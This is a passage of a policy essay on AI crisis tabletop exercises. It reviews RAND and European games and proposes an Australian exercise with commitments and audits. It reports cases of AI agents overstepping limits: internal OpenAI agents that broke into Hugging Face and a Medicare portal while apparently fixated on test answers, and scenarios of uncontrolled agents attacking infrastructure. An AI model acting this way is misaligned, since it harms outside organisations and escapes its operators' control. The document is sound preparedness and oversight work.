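4. The crisis changes, usually for the worse. After another briefing they recommend a new response and look back critically at their first one.
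5. In some sessions, they also work out what the government could have done beforehand.
6. A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and list the questions that divided the players, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they wished somebody had written.

The main strength of RAND's method is that it gives nearly the same problem to several groups and looks for what they have in common. Most exercises happen once, so nobody can tell whether a surprising decision came from the problem or from one persuasive player. The short format also makes it easier to recruit busy people, although Grunnan and Fridheim found that players who had prepared generally performed better.

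The weakness of these exercises is that nobody works out whether the players' decisions would have succeeded. RAND writes both turns in advance, which makes the scenarios "closed" in Stern's sense. A group that orders every suspect data centre offline in the first turn will face the same second turn as a group that does nothing. That is reasonable for a two-hour exercise, but it means the exercises are much better at showing what people would want in a crisis than what would help them.

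Players can also ask for capabilities without paying for them. A real Principals Committee would have to find the money for any backup systems it wanted for finance, food and health care, and might be less enthusiastic about them as a result.

RAND's Rich Girven says the games are meant to give structured feedback to a policy area that is still largely speculative (Girven). That purpose is closer to research than to training, so it would be unfair to judge the games only by how many commitments they produce.

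### An attack that nobody can trace

The loss-of-control scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, begins with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents, programs that act on their own, carried out the attack and that no person controls them. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

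The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they needed China's cooperation quickly, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses are incompatible, so a president who mobilised against China because he was 60% sure of its guilt would run a 40% risk of antagonising a government whose help he badly needed.

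This is probably the most useful finding from the four sessions, because it explains why tracing an attack quickly would matter so much. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and better protecting military communications.

In every session, players wanted to switch off the machines most at risk but didn't know which those were, or whether the government could switch them off. They resorted to the homeland security department's list of critical infrastructure sectors but wanted far more detail. The regulator in the ice storm, by contrast, had a list of exempt customers. Many of the robots might also be imports, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers.

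Players disagreed on some questions that more information might not have settled. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

Smith and colleagues published their report on 22 October 2025, shortly before the date of the fictional crisis (late 2025 or early 2026). They list seven main capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted, but give no owner, budget or deadline for any of them. This is unsurprising, because a research organisation can't assign work to the Pentagon.

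They propose running more exercises next. In some, the players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or receive a finished playbook to criticise. Letting players trace the attack would be a good experiment, because if they know who attacked them and still can't agree on a response, then tracing the attack was a smaller obstacle than it seemed.

### What the players found and what the scenario assumed

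*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and starts a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

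Early warning helps in any pandemic, so a health ministry could have reached that conclusion without an AI scenario. But that also makes the recommendation safer, because a government can act on it without first settling the argument about AI.

The results of the societal warfare games call for more caution. RAND ran seven of these two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND reports that the campaign succeeds because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies. This may well be true, but a game can't establish it, because the public in the game presumably reacted as the scenario's writers decided.

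Players also struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. That is better evidence because it happened during the exercise, although a group that includes law students may be slower than the real National Security Council. Players also warned that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. The exercise did not test this, because every player sat on a federal committee and nobody played a governor.

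### Relying on the company's word

Predd, Chessen and Smith (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, 2025) ran a scenario six times. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true before deciding how to respond. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

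A similar problem arose in Europe, where RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

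The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A simple threshold might be three hospitals taken offline by attacks within a day. Ministers could argue months beforehand about whether three is the right number.

They also had no independent way to assess how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer's voluntary, possibly biased account. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. Adding a condition to a funding contract would be a fairly cheap corrective action, and a finance ministry could do it before any crisis.

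In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety measures. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that wouldn't affect copies of the new model on criminals' own computers. The change is well designed because it tests whether the players have any plan that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

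RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, also raises the problem of dependence on the labs. Most of the discussion concerned lost jobs, falling tax revenue and the power of AI companies, but the paper also recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI systems themselves instead of trusting the labs' own reports.

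The agreement between these reports is encouraging, but the reports aren't fully independent. They share a method, and Gregory Smith is an author of all five reports on the American series. The scenarios also make the result more likely. If the only detailed information about FlowGPT comes from its developer, the players are bound to notice that they rely on it. I still find the conclusion convincing, mainly because it doesn't depend much on the games. A company that has built a new model will nearly always know more about it than a minister does.

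### Who sat in the cabinet's chairs

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says that it has run "hundreds" of these simulations (RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*). The five American reports cover 53 of them. Their players, and those in the European sessions, held a wide range of ranks:

| Exercise | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | 4 | 7 current or former principals, 10 current or former government staff, 33 analysts |
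| **Viral uplift** | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts |
| **Societal warfare** | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, among others |
| **Economic and societal impacts** | 26 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts and think tank researchers |
| **European cyber misuse** | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each |

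The loss-of-control sessions allow a rough comparison by players' rank. All 11 players in the fourth session were current or former officials, and three of them counted as principals. In the third session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, and none was a principal. Yet tracing the attack, shutting down machines and cooperating with China came up in all four sessions. This fits the earlier evidence that stand-ins can find most of the issues a leader would.

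Smith and colleagues don't report each session's final recommendation to the president, so it is unclear whether the two groups would have made the same choices. Publishing those recommendations alongside the players' ranks would be an easy way to learn more. Four sessions would prove little, but the ten on viral uplift would be somewhat informative, and hundreds could be very informative.

A leader's own choice would matter most in the European scenario. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had made a mistake and damaging a company it had promoted as a national asset. Officials can describe those consequences accurately, but ministers would have to defend them to voters, so a minister who had announced the funding might wait longer to act than the official playing her.

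None of these reports identifies a law, budget or procedure that changed because of an exercise. RAND started the American series on its own initiative and paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts, so no agency had asked for the results or promised to use them. Some serving officials took part, however, and may have made changes at work afterwards without telling RAND.

RAND could find out fairly easily whether the exercises led to changes by emailing players six months later and asking each for one thing their organisation had changed as a result. At ten players a session, even 200 sessions would involve at most 2,000 people. Many wouldn't reply, and some would exaggerate, but RAND could check the specific answers against published plans or budgets.

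A government that hosts an exercise is in a better position to act on the findings. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary and recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios. However, this recommendation is too general to be a binding commitment.

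### What the labs rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they thought a major event would come within six to 12 months.

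If this account is right, these rehearsals may be the clearest case of senior decision-makers playing themselves in an AI crisis. But the crisis they reportedly rehearse is a public and political revolt against the industry. The planners look for worst cases and assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after gaining ground in the midterm elections. According to Curi, they concentrate on educating members of Congress quickly, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

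There is a reasonable case for this, because Congress might otherwise pass a law that doesn't work, such as one requiring an off switch that can't shut down models people have already downloaded. But the companies also have a financial interest in which laws pass, and briefing senators well won't restore the water supply.

European officials in the FlowGPT sessions also saw an opportunity in a crisis, and discussed using the attention and money it would bring to pay for lasting preparations. Whoever has a proposal drafted when a crisis comes may have a large advantage, as Britain's emergency bill from Exercise Cygnus suggests. At present that could easily be AI companies, if they are preparing for a crisis while governments are still discussing what counts as one.

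OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The statement gives no details of who takes part, how often the exercises are held or what has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment. The labs may also rehearse technical emergencies, such as shutting down a model that is attacking other computers, without telling journalists.

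An AI lab's chief executive could turn a lesson from such an exercise into a binding commitment much faster than a cabinet could, because the chief executive controls the staff and most of the budget. The US Department of Homeland Security had a similar advantage after Cyber Storm. But auditors could check the department's list of fixes, while outsiders have to rely on a lab's own account of what its exercises achieved.

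News coverage since mid-October 2026 doesn't seem to include any new AI crisis exercise held by a government, alone or with AI labs. That is weak evidence that none has taken place, because even senior officials can be unaware of an exercise. Britain's health secretary never heard about Exercise Alice, although his own department was responsible for following it up.

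## Designing an exercise for a frontier AI incident

In a frontier AI incident, one of the most capable AI models causes serious harm or is about to. Two smaller incidents in 2026 are useful for designing an exercise because their dates are known unusually precisely. In both, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got into another organisation's computers without permission. The people involved then took far longer to inform one another than the agents had taken to get in.

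### Where the time went

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes what followed. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it was among those affected. On 20 July it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

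OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its models were behind the breach, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face got confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. An exercise that opens with news of an attack would skip those months, much as Cygnus skipped the first six weeks of its pandemic.

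The second incident took place on 18 June in California, which was already 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Stage | Dates (2026) | Time taken |
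|---|---|---|
| **Agent breaks in, OpenAI's security team records it** | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| **OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare** | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| **The prime minister's office hears** | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then spent four days confirming the problem before telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. On 19 September, a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute and was told that no one had. The official in charge said the agency had been concentrating on verifying and fixing the problem.

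OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had learned to inform people even with partial information. Both organisations had a respectable reason to delay, so the habit is hard to break just by telling people to be quicker. They need to practise passing on a report that might be wrong.

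Senior leaders can meet without exchanging important news. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company formally notified the government of the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it when they met. If he didn't, the delay had begun inside OpenAI, and a better relationship with ministers would not have shortened it.

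### Who can decide what

In a serious incident, a chief executive, minister or agency head will probably have to decide whether to declare an incident, restrict a model, notify a regulator, warn rival labs, ask a cloud provider to act, speak publicly and contact a foreign government.

The law is clearest about notifying a regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California's SB 53 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the code is voluntary, but labs that don't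 sign must show another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

Neither of the 2026 breaches seems to have put anyone in physical danger, so California's 24-hour deadline probably wouldn't have applied. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator.

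The power to restrict a model is patchier. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A president might try to use general emergency powers, but a lawyer should research whether they apply before the exercise, because the eight senior participants can't settle that question in an afternoon.

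| Decision | Who can make it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Declare an incident** | Each lab and government, by its own criteria | A shared threshold |
| **Restrict a model** | The lab, or the European Commission in the EU | A dedicated power in American federal law |
| **Notify a regulator** | The lab, with deadlines in the EU, California and soon New York | A duty in Australia, until its bill passes |
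| **Warn rival labs** | The lab, if it chooses | A duty to warn, since the deadlines concern reports to governments |
| **Ask a cloud provider to act** | Anyone can ask, and the provider decides | An agreed official who can order it within hours |
| **Speak publicly** | Every organisation involved | A way to settle disagreements about timing |
| **Contact a foreign government** | Governments, or the lab itself | Agreement on who calls first |

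People disagree about what would justify declaring an incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, found no common definition of "loss of control". A bill from two American senators would include an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which describes the Medicare breach well. Other definitions would exclude the breach because they require that humans have no clear path to regaining control.

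Stix and colleagues instead suggest three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss causes great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss is permanent and could mean human extinction. These degrees would help a minister explain to the public how bad an incident was, but they are less helpful on the first morning, when nobody yet knows how much harm there will be or how long it will last. A threshold for declaring an incident should depend on something engineers can check within an hour, such as whether an agent may have entered someone else's computer system.

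Some decisions shouldn't wait for a senior decision-maker. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its monitoring so that the most severe alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A chief executive who wanted to approve each pause would slow this down, but only someone at that level can make sure the rule is followed and protect an engineer who stops an expensive training run over a false alarm. When OpenAI published the report in August, it was still planning to clarify who decides when to isolate systems, notify affected parties and resume work.

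An exercise can show a chief executive how much time the lab loses by waiting for her decision, and facilitators can then ask her to delegate it. This is a better reason to invite principals than the hope that they will make brilliant decisions under pressure.

### Plans that people could write in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how labs, cloud providers and governments would respond together. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and each organisation would file what it would do in each, what would trigger the action and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then compare the filings and discover, for example, that a lab expects its cloud provider to shut down servers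 within an hour while the provider expects to see a court order first.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist. A written trigger takes away room to negotiate, and a badly chosen one causes false alarms or misses real harm. Possible incentives include access to public computing resources and a bond that the organisation forfeits if it doesn't act when its trigger is met. A registry could fill up with what Clarke called fantasy documents, so it's important to update the scenarios after drills and real incidents, as Mengesha suggests. Organisers needn't wait for a new authority, because a lab, a cloud provider and one ministry could exchange three pages each before an exercise.

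*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidents and deliberate escalation, which someone has to authorise, against an AI system that works to undermine human control. Circuit-breakers are automatic interventions set up beforehand, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. Both kinds of response have three levels of severity. For escalation, these run from closer monitoring and isolation, through shutting down networks and denying computing power, to cutting off electricity and accepting catastrophic side effects.

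The scheme helps in deciding whom to invite. A lab's managers can install a circuit-breaker, but only a head of government could credibly agree to black out a country. The scheme is harder to use in the first hours of an incident, because responders would have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into either category. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding the answers to a test, which isn't the same as seeking power, but they broke through several barriers to get those answers. Players in an exercise should face the same ambiguity.

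Governments have begun to write plans too. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. An American or Australian official calling Beijing about an incident would want to know which level their Chinese counterpart was likely to choose. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, refers to the country's general crisis management framework in connection with AI incidents. Using that framework seems sensible because officials already know it, but they would still need to agree on what should activate it.

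### A day for the staff

The design below is for an exercise in Australia in March 2027. Australia has the most detailed baseline, and its government will probably still be working on the AI bill, so a lesson from the exercise could easily change the law. The dates, sums and commitments are invented.

Three weeks before the principals meet, about 25 of their staff spend a day on the same problem. They include the lab's on-call security engineers, the cloud provider's duty managers, people from Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, and each organisation's lawyers. They start with one ambiguous alert and use their real contact lists to work out how the news would get from the engineer who sees it to the prime minister's office. They should ring a few of the numbers to see who answers.

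Two engineers from outside these organisations judge whether the players' actions would work, a step that RAND's exercises lacked. If someone proposes suspending one account, an engineer might reply that copies of the agent are running on two others.

Before leaving, each player anonymously writes down the gap that worries them most. The organisers then turn the most important gaps into no more than six draft commitments, each with an owner, a deadline, a budget and someone who can enforce it. The lawyers have the remaining three weeks to object, so that no principal can put off a decision by saying they need legal advice.

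### Three hours for the principals

Eight people take part: the chief executives of the lab, a rival lab and the cloud provider; two ministers; the heads of the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute; and, because the lab is in San Francisco, a senior American official. Giving a speech doesn't count as taking part. At the American government's first AI exercise with companies in 2024, the director of the agency running it gave opening remarks and a senior FBI official gave closing remarks, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

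Some principals will send a deputy. Altman declined to appear at the Australian inquiry and sent Kwon instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Organisers should accept a deputy who has written authority to sign, but record that a deputy took part.

After a ten-minute briefing, the facilitator introduces four injects:

| Session time | Inject | Decisions |
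|---|---|---|
| **0:10** | Monday, 09:00. An alert suggests that one of the lab's test agents has entered an outside computer system. Engineers can't rule out a false alarm. | Does the lab pause similar tests? Who declares an incident? |
| **0:45** | Monday, 16:00. Engineers are 60% sure that the system handles Australian health payments. | Whom does the lab tell today? Does it warn its rivals? |
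| **1:15** | Tuesday, 07:00. Copies of the agent are running on rented servers. Shutting these down would also stop a service that pharmacies use to order medicines. | Who asks the cloud provider to act? Who pays for the disruption? |
| **1:45** | Tuesday, 11:00. A journalist has the story, and New Zealand asks whether the agent is in its hospitals too. | Who speaks first, and to whom? |

Each player writes down an answer before anyone speaks. This takes two minutes, makes it harder for players to defer to the most senior person in the room, and leaves a record of where people disagreed. The third inject has two versions. If the lab paused its tests on Monday morning, there are two copies of the agent on the rented servers, and if it didn't, there are 20. This gives the players' decisions consequences and requires the organisers to write only one extra page.

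The second inject deals with the delay that most embarrassed OpenAI. If the lab notifies the government on Monday, there is a 40% chance that it wastes, say, a day's work for ten people. If it waits until Wednesday to be certain, there is a 60% chance that an agent stays in a payments system for two more days. Most ministers would want the call on Monday, and the lab's chief executive should hear that from them before a real incident.

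### Signing or refusing

The injects end at 2:10. After a 15-minute debrief, the principals spend the last 35 minutes on the draft commitments, which might include these:

- By 30 April, the lab's head of security will have a procedure for telephoning any organisation whose systems an agent may have entered, within 24 hours of the first suspicion.
- By 31 May, the National Cyber Security Coordinator will run a contact point that is staffed day and night, with A$3 million a year, and will pass each report to the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the responsible minister's office within four hours.
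- By 31 May, the cloud provider will name duty managers who can suspend an account within two hours of a request in an agreed form.
- By 30 June, the two labs will start sending each other warnings on a form that covers only technical signs of an attack.
- From the day of signing, the lab and the government will show each other their public statements in advance, but neither may delay the other's by more than 12 hours.

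The last of these comes from the Medicare emails. A minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and a Services Australia official planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Asking for advance notice is reasonable, but requiring mutual agreement would let either side delay telling the public indefinitely.

For each draft, the principal whose organisation would do the work signs, changes a detail and signs, or refuses and gives a reason. Nobody may sign a promise to "consider" something. A refusal is a useful result. If the cloud provider won't sign because it expects lawsuits from customers whose accounts it suspends, the people drafting the bill learn that they may need to protect the provider from them.

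Someone must also be able to enforce what each signatory promises. Ministers answer to parliament for the government's promises. Until the bill passes, the government could write the companies' promises into its contracts with them, or use a bond like the one Mengesha proposes. A promise backed by neither may still be worth having, but the organisers shouldn't count it as binding.

### Checking at 90 and 180 days

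An outside body should check every signed commitment after 90 and 180 days and publish the results without asking the participants for approval, since American reports on exercises have stalled at the approval stage. Government auditors could check the ministries, and an independent AI research organisation could check the companies. As a partial precedent, OpenAI engaged two such organisations, METR and Redwood Research, after the attack on Hugging Face, and they were to publish both their terms of engagement and their findings. However, they were assessing how the models had behaved, not whether managers had kept their commitments.

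The 90-day check includes an unannounced test. At 02:42 on a Thursday, the time and weekday of OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the lab sends a message marked as a test, and the checkers time its progress. At 180 days, the staff and the principals work through a new scenario that tests the same gaps, perhaps one about criminals misusing a model the lab has already released. Changing the scenario stops people from repeating memorised answers, and retesting the same gaps shows whether anyone has closed them.

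| Measure | In 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **From the lab's record of a breach to notifying the victim** | At least 29 days | 24 hours |
| **From the message's arrival to someone reading it** | Almost 36 hours | 30 minutes |
| **From the message's arrival to the AI Safety Institute hearing** | 9 days | 4 hours |
| **Signed actions closed after 180 days, with evidence** | No baseline | 75% |
| **Reports that turn out to be false alarms** | No baseline | None, but count them |

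A lab could meet the first target by not looking hard for breaches, since the target counts time only from when the lab records one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old tests, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. The checkers should also measure the time from the agent's action, which was 54 days in that case.

The table deliberately omits the prime minister's office, because the prime minister doesn't need to hear within hours about every case like the Medicare breach, which he called minor. If ten labs each sent two reports a week, the contact point would receive 1,040 a year, and forwarding them all to his office would soon create another unread inbox. False alarms belong in the table for the same reason. If 95% of the reports are false, the threshold is probably too low.

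People tend to do the easiest actions first, so the checkers should name the most important one before the exercise and report on it separately.

### Obstacles and what to do about them

Lawyers for the labs will worry that if two rivals agreed during the exercise to delay their next models, a competition authority might see a conspiracy to restrict supply. The exercise therefore never asks them to make such an agreement. The rivals exchange only technical warnings, as banks already do through FS-ISAC, and a competition lawyer is present who can stop any conversation. If ministers conclude that they would want all labs to pause together in an emergency, they should find out whether a government could order the pause, so that the labs don't have to agree on it among themselves.

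Liability is a harder problem because it discourages companies from reporting early. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI discovered its own role, according to The Record, and a cautious lawyer would tell any company in that position to say little. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Australia expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, but Head Topics reports that the government is also considering criminal offences for the worst failures to comply. Engineers will call early only if the protection is clear enough for them to rely on before a lawyer has studied the case. The exercise can test this by giving the lab's lawyer the draft rule during the second inject and timing how long she takes to approve the call.

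Companies also keep quiet while they investigate. Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). If the exercise uses an invented breach, nobody has to reveal a real weakness to take part. The published results can show whether each action is finished without describing the weakness it addresses. Mengesha's registry is similar, with public scenarios and restricted responses.

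The people who sign the commitments may leave before the 180 days are up, so each commitment should be tied to a post. A new minister or chief executive should have to sign it again or refuse within 30 days of starting.

Public relations could also ruin the exercise, in a less obvious way. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes how labs already plan for the public reaction to disasters, including a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. A minister and a chief executive would both welcome publicity about their preparations. The organisers should allow no photographs or press releases until the 180-day results come out. They should state this condition before offering anyone a seat, because some principals may lose interest.

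The pace of AI development is the most serious objection to a 180-day cycle. OpenAI changed its monitoring rules within weeks of the attack, so an exercise written in June would have tested obsolete procedures in September. Official guidance is also slow. China's guidelines for AI emergencies took nine months to get from draft to final version. But the seven decisions change more slowly than the technology. Whatever the next model can do, someone will still have to decide whether to tell a government about something that is 60% certain. The organisers can keep the decisions, have an outside engineer rewrite the injects in the fortnight before the exercise, and repeat the timed test message every month. Within 30 days of a real incident, the principals could meet for an hour to review whether what they had signed helped.

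### Using the exercises to test the claim

One exercise in Australia can't show whether principals need to take part, because nobody would know what their deputies would have achieved. Several governments could find out by holding two exercises each and staggering them. Suppose ten governments join, and the organisers draw lots to decide which five start with principals:

| | March 2027 | September 2027 |
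|---|---|---|
| **Five governments** | Principals play | Deputies play |
| **The other five** | Deputies play | Principals play |

Each round includes both kinds of exercise. If all the principals took part in the later round, and an event like the Medicare breach had made every government keener to commit by then, the principals' presence could be mistaken for the cause. The study also compares each government with itself, so differences in how well organised they are matter less.

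The two exercises should deal with different gaps of similar difficulty. Otherwise the second group would review the first group's answers, as the American principals probably did in 2016. After a deputies' exercise, the principals get the same draft commitments on paper and have a week to sign or refuse. The principals have the same authority in both cases, but they sit through only one of the exercises.

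The main outcome is the share of draft commitments that become binding and that the outside body confirms as closed after 180 days. Suppose this share is 25 percentage points higher on average in exercises with principals, and the difference varies between governments with a standard deviation of 25 points. Ten governments would then give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the average difference were half as large, with the same variation, the organisers would need about 34 governments for the same chance, which is probably too many to recruit.

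The strict form of the claim would be much easier to refute, because a single binding commitment from a deputies' exercise would be enough. If the two kinds of exercise do about equally well, governments could save their ministers three hours and ask only for their signatures. The test messages at 90 days measure coordination separately, and deputies could easily do better on that measure, since they are more likely to be the ones who answer the phone.

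This test has two limitations. A lab's chief executive can't attend ten sessions, so the test would vary only the rank of the government players and would provide little evidence on whether lab executives need to play. The first round would also affect the second, because deputies who play in September may work for a minister who learned a lot in March. That would improve the deputies' results and hide part of the benefit of the minister's attendance. The organisers can check for this by comparing the two groups in March alone, but with five governments in each group they would detect only a very large difference.
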